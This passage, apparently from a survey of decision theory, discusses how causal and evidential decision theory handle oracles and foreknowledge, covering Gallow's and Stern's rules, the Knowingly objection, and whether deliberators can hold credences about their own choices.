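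The last column of the table gives the scores for the two oracle cases, using the imaging function from *Decision and Foreknowledge*. On these scores, you should flip the white coin, because −30 is better than −90, and buy the armour, because 8 is better than 2. EDT gives the same answer about the coin but not about the armour. The pauper who refrains ends up slightly richer, but the pauper who buys does much more good by her choice.

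The rule becomes harder to apply when you have more than two options. Gallow describes a choice between three boxes in which P beats Q by 115, Q beats R by 80, and R beats P by 15. He doesn't think circular preferences are rational, so he accepts the strongest comparisons first and drops any that would complete a circle. This ranks P first, then Q, then R. He admits that the full theory will occasionally favor an act that does less good than some alternative no matter what the world is like. That is an awkward result for a causalist, although it can't happen with only two options.

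David James Barnett and Abelard Podgorski have also defended the two-option rule, which Jack Spencer calls MaxRat. Spencer agrees that a theory shouldn't withdraw permissions when you use them, but thinks that it should sometimes withdraw prohibitions when you violate them. By that standard, CDT is wrong about the black coin but not necessarily about the armour. In *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?* (2021), he objects that MaxRat conflicts with a principle called Knowingly, on which you may choose an option if you know that you will choose it and that it is better than every alternative.

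*It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best* sets out the objection with a choice between two envelopes. If a perfect predictor foresaw that Amelia would take envelope *a*, he put $1 in *a* and nothing in *b*. If he foresaw that she would take *b*, he put $2 in *b* and nothing in *a*. If Amelia knows that she will take *a*, she also knows that *a* holds $1 and *b* is empty, so Knowingly permits her to take *a*. But MaxRat requires her to take *b*, which scores 2, while *a* scores 1. A pauper who knows that she won't buy the armour is in a similar position.

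Gallow accepts that MaxRat conflicts with the principle, but replies that CDT and Spencer's own theory do too. Suppose Casey is 99% confident that he will take envelope *c*. The predictor put $1 in *c* if she foresaw this, and $100 in envelope *d* if she foresaw that he would take *d*. Then *c* has an expected value of 99 cents and *d* has an expected value of $1, so CDT requires him to take *d*. But if 99% confidence can be enough for knowledge, Casey may know that he will take *c* and that it is the better envelope.

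Spencer could reply that you can't know one option is better than another if its expected value is lower. Gallow thinks this confuses two senses of "expect". You might know that Grant is taller than Emilia even if a tiny chance that a growth ray has made her enormous raises her expected height above his. Gallow also notes that it can be rational to buy insurance you know you won't need.

This is a good reply to Knowingly as it stands, but Spencer could restrict the principle to cases where any remaining doubt is too small to matter given the stakes. CDT would satisfy this weaker principle but MaxRat would not. Casey should take *d* only because there is a small probability of a large prize. If we keep the prizes the same and make him more confident that he will take *c*, CDT soon requires him to take *c*. But MaxRat requires Amelia to take *b* however confident she is that she will take *a*,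 unless she is certain.

### Whether an old problem is a defense

You can test Gallow's claim that the problem isn't new by removing the oracle. Suppose a perfect predictor has put money in two boxes. If she predicted that you would take the left box, she put $10 in it and $2 in the right one. If she predicted that you would take the right box, she put $9 in the left one and $11 in the right one. Then

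U(left) = 9 + C(left)

U(right) = 11 − 9 · C(left)

These formulas are the same as in the pauper's case, and EDT again favors the option that leaves you with 11. Anyone who thinks the pauper refutes CDT should explain why these boxes don't already refute it. If you are a causalist who has accepted such cases, the oracle gives you no further reason to worry.

But some causalists can't say this. If choices are outside interventions, as Hitchcock believes, setting out for Damascus would not make you more confident that Death is there, and CDT's advice would be stable. But with an oracle, the value of flipping the black coin would still depend on how likely you think you are to flip it. For these causalists, foreknowledge creates an instability that predictors didn't. Stern likewise finds that evidence about the outcome of a choice causes trouble for existing interventionist theories. Gallow's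 claim that the problem is old depends on his rejection of the view that choices are outside interventions.

Even for other causalists, an old problem isn't necessarily harmless. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer 2021) describes a single choice in which following CDT loses money on average, then extends it into a Dutch book, a series of deals that together guarantee a loss. If CDT has faults this serious, clearing it of another does little to defend it.

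Gallow can accept this, because he had already proposed to revise orthodox CDT. His revision keeps the causalist idea he wants to defend, that an act is worth choosing because of the good it would do. Under his revision, the pauper should buy the armour because armour saves lives, even though she already knows she will live.

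## When the choice itself is foretold

An oracle could also foretell your choice. Suppose you may take either $1 or $100, and she tells you that you will take the $1.

Gallow thinks you should take the $100. It was the rational choice before the oracle spoke, and her news changes neither what you want nor what each option would get you. If she is right, you won't take it, but people often know that they are about to act irrationally. Somebody may know that he is going to sleep in and miss an important meeting. He tells himself that since he will miss the meeting anyway, he has no reason to get up. This is bad reasoning, because his only basis for knowing that he will miss the meeting is that he knows he will stay in bed. If he got up, he would no longer know that he was going to miss it.

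Gallow concludes that deliberation can defeat foreknowledge, and that you shouldn't take for granted anything deliberation could defeat. Suppose you start to consider the $100 seriously, see that it is better, form the intention to take it, and watch yourself carry out that intention. As you do, you should become more confident that you will succeed and less confident in the prophecy. By the end you should be nearly certain that the oracle was wrong or that you misremembered what she said. If you take the $1 instead, you may have known all along that you would, but that doesn't make it inevitable. Ismael's *Author Response to Commentaries* (2024) makes a similar point about ordinary predictions. If people tell you what they expect you to do, you can do something else, so whether they are right depends on what you do, not the other way round.

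CDT gives the right answer here even if you never come to doubt the oracle. Taking the $100 would get you $100 in every world, so its utility is 100 and the utility of taking the $1 is 1, even if you are certain that you will take the $1. EDT has more trouble with that certainty. The news-value of taking the $100 depends on your credences conditional on taking it, and the usual formula for these divides by your credence that you will take it, which is zero. An evidentialist could avoid this by never being quite certain, or by agreeing with Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) that this formula is the wrong way to understand conditional probability. Either way, she too would recommend the $100.

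### Smoking after the test result

In a case of Stern's that Gallow calls Future Medical Test, smoking causes lung cancer only by blackening your lungs. You would enjoy smoking but hate to get cancer. The oracle tells you that a future medical test will find that your lungs have blackened.

Stern thinks you should clearly smoke, because you already know your lungs will blacken and may as well enjoy the cigarettes. Hitchcock's rule, which has you suppose the act first and then update on the foreknowledge, gives the same answer. But Stern then adds a gene that also blackens people's lungs and makes them less susceptible to cancer. Given that your lungs will blacken, not smoking would be a sign that you have this gene. Hitchcock's rule therefore gives you a cancer-related reason not to smoke, even though not smoking can't give you the gene.

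Stern's own rule removes this reason. It divides what you know into ordinary evidence E and foreknowledge F. In Gallow's notation, the value of an act is

S(A) = (C0 | E) · would_AF · D

You update only on the ordinary evidence, then suppose that you do A and that F comes about, as if an outside intervention had produced each. In the smoking case, you imagine that something blackens your lungs regardless of your genes and of whether you smoke. Smoking then gives you pleasure at no extra risk, and abstaining is not evidence that you have the gene. Stern bases the rule on an idea he finds in Frank Ramsey, that while you deliberate, you should treat your choice as irrelevant to anything you regard as settled. Usually that is only the past, but it can include part of the future if an oracle has foretold it.

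In the original case, Stern didn't say what besides smoking might blacken your lungs. Gallow adds that you are very confident nothing else does, and he notes that Stern's rule recommends smoking with or without this addition. With it, you can also infer from the oracle's news that you will probably smoke. Gallow thinks you shouldn't smoke. If a friend heard the prophecy, smoked, and died of lung cancer, you would think that smoking had killed him and that he could have lived.

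To see what CDT recommends, suppose smoking is worth 1 to you and having black lungs is worth −10.

| What happens | What smoking would be worth | What abstaining would be worth |
|---|---|---|
| You smoke, and this blackens your lungs | −9 | 0 |
| You abstain, and the oracle was wrong | −9 | 0 |
| You abstain, and something else blackens your lungs | −9 | −10 |

If p is your credence in the last row, then

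U(abstain) − U(smoke) = 9 − 10p

CDT therefore favors abstaining unless you are more than 90% confident that you will abstain and your lungs will blacken anyway. If you insisted that the oracle must be right, you would become confident of this as you decided to abstain, and CDT would then favor smoking. Gallow relies on his point about deliberation to avoid this result. Since you are confident that only smoking blackens lungs, finding yourself abstaining is evidence that the oracle was wrong. So p stays low, and CDT continues to favor abstaining.

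This doesn't work in the version with the gene, because the gene may be a better explanation than a mistaken oracle. As you lean toward abstaining, p rises and CDT's advice changes, as it does in Death in Damascus. On Gallow's stable rule you should still abstain, because abstaining scores −1 and smoking −9, ignoring the gene's protection. On Stern's rule you should smoke in both versions, since your lungs are black either way and −9 is better than −10.

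### Taking $1 over $100

Gallow's main objection to Stern's rule again uses the choice between $1 and $100, but this time the oracle tells you that you will take the $100. To evaluate taking the $1, you would have to suppose that you take only the $1 while holding fixed that you take the $100, which is impossible.

Gallow suggests first supposing that you take the $100, then supposing that you take the $1 instead. The second supposition cancels the first, so taking the $1 is worth $1, as it should be. However, you can also deduce from the prophecy that you will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If this counts as foreknowledge, it stays fixed when you suppose that you take the $1, and both options are worth $100. You could count only what the oracle actually says as foreknowledge. But she might say only that you will be $100 richer in ten minutes, and then Stern's rule would again permit you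 to take the $1.

Stern replied in a footnote in *The Chances of Choices* that the rule is meant for people who can regard the foretold fact as coming about independently of their choice. As Stern reads Gallow's examples, the person is certain that the fact will come about because of what she is choosing. She should therefore be certain that she isn't making a genuine choice, so the norms of rational choice don't apply to her. Since the rule doesn't evaluate her options, it doesn't permit her to take the $1.

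This is hard to accept about someone who can simply pick up the $100. It also fits badly with one of Stern's reasons for developing the rule, which was that people who wrongly believe in oracles need advice too.

The reply also works only for people who are certain. Stern holds that you should base your choice on the possibilities in which it is genuine, however unlikely they are. Suppose you are 99.9% confident that you will be $100 richer because you will take the $100, but you think there is a 0.1% chance that the money will come from somewhere else, whatever you take. Your choice might then be genuine, so under Stern's rule only the 0.1% chance matters. In that case you end up $100 richer either way, so you may take the $1. Future Medical Test raises the same problem, because in Gallow's example you are very confident, but not certain, that nothing else blackens lungs. Under Stern's rule,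 you should still smoke because of a possibility that you consider remote.

### Chance Indifference

Stern also needs to explain why foreknowledge would stop a choice from being genuine. Interventionists already require that a genuine choice have no causes among the other factors in the situation. But a choice could meet this requirement and still have effects that an oracle foresees.

Stern's reason is a principle called Chance Indifference, which says that a choice is genuine only if, just before you make it, every option has the same chance. With two options, that means 50% each. Stern's chances take account of your evidence, including what an oracle has told you. When the pregnant woman in the earlier example learns that her baby will be underweight, the chance that she will smoke rises above 50%, because smoking is a cause of low weight. Her choice is then no longer genuine. If she instead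 supposes that something unconnected with her choice will make the baby underweight, the chances stay equal.

Stern needs some principle about chances even when there are no oracles. Suppose you know that one of two meteorologists is right, but not which. One gives rain in New Orleans and bad air in Shanghai an 80% chance each, and the other gives each a 40% chance. Neither event affects the other, but if you see rain in New Orleans, you should put more trust in the first meteorologist, and your credence in bad air in Shanghai should rise from 60% to about 67%. If you are unsure how likely you were to choose an act, choosing it could also be evidence about things it doesn't affect. Stern's condition of Chance Transparency removes this source of evidence by requiring you to be certain of the chances of your options. But you could be certain of the chances and still have foreknowledge, so Stern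 also needs Chance Indifference to deal with oracles.

Chance Indifference is very demanding. Hardly anybody offered $1 or $100 has a 50% chance of taking the $1, so this easy decision wouldn't be a genuine choice even without an oracle. Stern could still give advice about it by considering only what would happen if the choice were genuine. In *Correlation, Causation, and Choice* (2026), Stern grants that the principle may seem too strict, since upbringing, genes and personality incline people toward some options. Stern doesn't claim to have shown that the principle is true, and thinks that if it is false, that may be the start of a new argument against CDT's recommendations for anyone who treats choices as interventions. Gallow, who isn't an interventionist, believes that the past influences free choices and makes them predictable.

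### Credences about your own choice

A related view, about credences instead of chances, holds that you can't rationally have any credence about what you will choose while you are deciding. Isaac Levi's slogan for it was "deliberation crowds out prediction". This view matters to Gallow because many of his calculations use credences about your acts. He assumes without argument that you have a credence in every set of worlds, and so that you have these credences too.

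Wolfgang Spohn wrote in 1977 that probably anyone would find it absurd for people to assign probabilities to things under their own control. One argument for this view is that bets don't measure such probabilities. The odds at which you would bet on rain show how likely you think rain is. But if you are choosing between red and white wine and somebody offers you $20 to order the red, the offer just makes the red $20 more attractive. Your response shows how much you prefer one wine to the other, not how confident you are that you will order the red.

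Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, show that this follows from Ramsey's way of measuring belief, on which to have a credence is to be disposed to accept certain bets. Ramsey said that what you will do now is not "an intellectual problem" for you, because it is for you to make true rather than to find out. But he allowed that you can wonder about your later choices, such as whether you will keep something up.

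Wlodek Rabinowicz examined these arguments in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), along with the argument that act credences would be no use in making a choice. His reply to the betting argument was that if offering you a bet changes how likely you are to do something, the bet is a bad way to measure your credence, but you may still have one. Levi answered him in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* and maintained that you can't coherently deliberate about an act and predict it at the same time.

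Hájek thinks it is natural to have act credences. While you deliberate, you are uncertain what you will do, and probability is our best theory of uncertainty. You can surely judge that you are more likely to order red wine than to order red wine followed by port, and more likely to do either than to drink a shot of petrol. If you are deciding between two jobs and one employer adds $10,000 to the salary, you may well become more confident that you will take that job before you decide. Hájek also points out that on Levi's view, your credence would have to disappear when you began to deliberate and reappear when you finished, even if you learned nothing that would explain either change.

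These arguments make a complete ban hard to defend, but they don't show that a credence about your own act must work like your other credences. James Joyce, for example, rejects Levi's slogan and holds that deliberators have beliefs about what they will do, but he also thinks a deliberator may ignore any evidence she has about what she is likely to do. Liu and Price conclude that his disagreement with Levi is mostly about words, because Joyce counts as beliefs what Ramsey would have called intentions.

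On Joyce's view, you may ignore from the start the oracle's prophecy that you will take the $1, and become confident that you will take the $100 as you decide to take it. Gallow's advice is similar, except that Gallow expects your deliberation to give you evidence against the prophecy.

### What a ban would change

If act credences are the source of CDT's instability, banning them would remove the unstable advice but leave CDT with no advice in these cases. Without act credences, all you can say in Choosing the Chances is that the black coin is worth something between −90 and 30. The white coin is worth 0, so you can't rank the two. Similarly, armour is worth between 9 and 10 to the pauper, and going without it is worth between 2 and 11, so you can't rank those options either.

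According to a reply quoted in the blog post *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), it would indeed be absurd for an act's merits to depend on how likely you think you are to do it, but a ban is unnecessary because CDT doesn't use an act's probability to calculate its expected utility. The claim about CDT is true of the two oracle cases if you suppose by the chances, but not on Gallow's version, because Strong Centering gives an act one value in the worlds where you perform it and another in the worlds where you don't.

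A causalist could therefore drop Strong Centering. CDT would then always favor the black coin, by 30 to 0, and the armour, by 9 to 2. She could keep Causal Independence, so CDT would still recommend refusing the bet in Foreknown Loss. But Gallow thinks the advice to flip the black coin is unacceptable. The causalist might reply that while you are deliberating, you are never certain that you will flip it. But you don't need a credence about your choice to know that if you flip the black coin, you will lose $90 that you could have kept by flipping the white one.

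Dropping Strong Centering doesn't remove the instability in Death in Damascus, which comes from the prediction. The value of going to Aleppo is your credence that Death is in Damascus. That credence isn't directly about your choice, but if Death's predictions are perfect, he is in Damascus if and only if you will go there, so you can't form a credence about where he is without forming the same credence about where you will go. Hájek raises this as a general problem for the ban. If you are deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and your wife will worry if and only if you choose Iraq, then under the ban you can't have a credence about whether she will worry.

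Making Death less reliable doesn't remove the problem. Suppose he predicts either choice correctly 90% of the time. Then

C(Death in Aleppo) = 0.1 + 0.8 · C(Aleppo)

If you think there is a 50% chance that Death is in Aleppo, you are committed to thinking there is a 50% chance that you will go there. Treating choices as outside interventions would break this connection and keep CDT's advice stable, but a ban on having credences about your own acts doesn't imply that view of choice.

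CDT could still give advice wherever one option is at least as good as the others in every world. You don't need act credences to see that taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more in Newcomb's problem, or that $100 is better than $1. EDT would lose less than CDT, because it needs only credences in results *given* acts, and Ramsey thought you could have these without having credences in the acts themselves. Gallow's stable rule also needs only these conditional credences, and a ban on act credences wouldn't change its advice about the coins or the armour.
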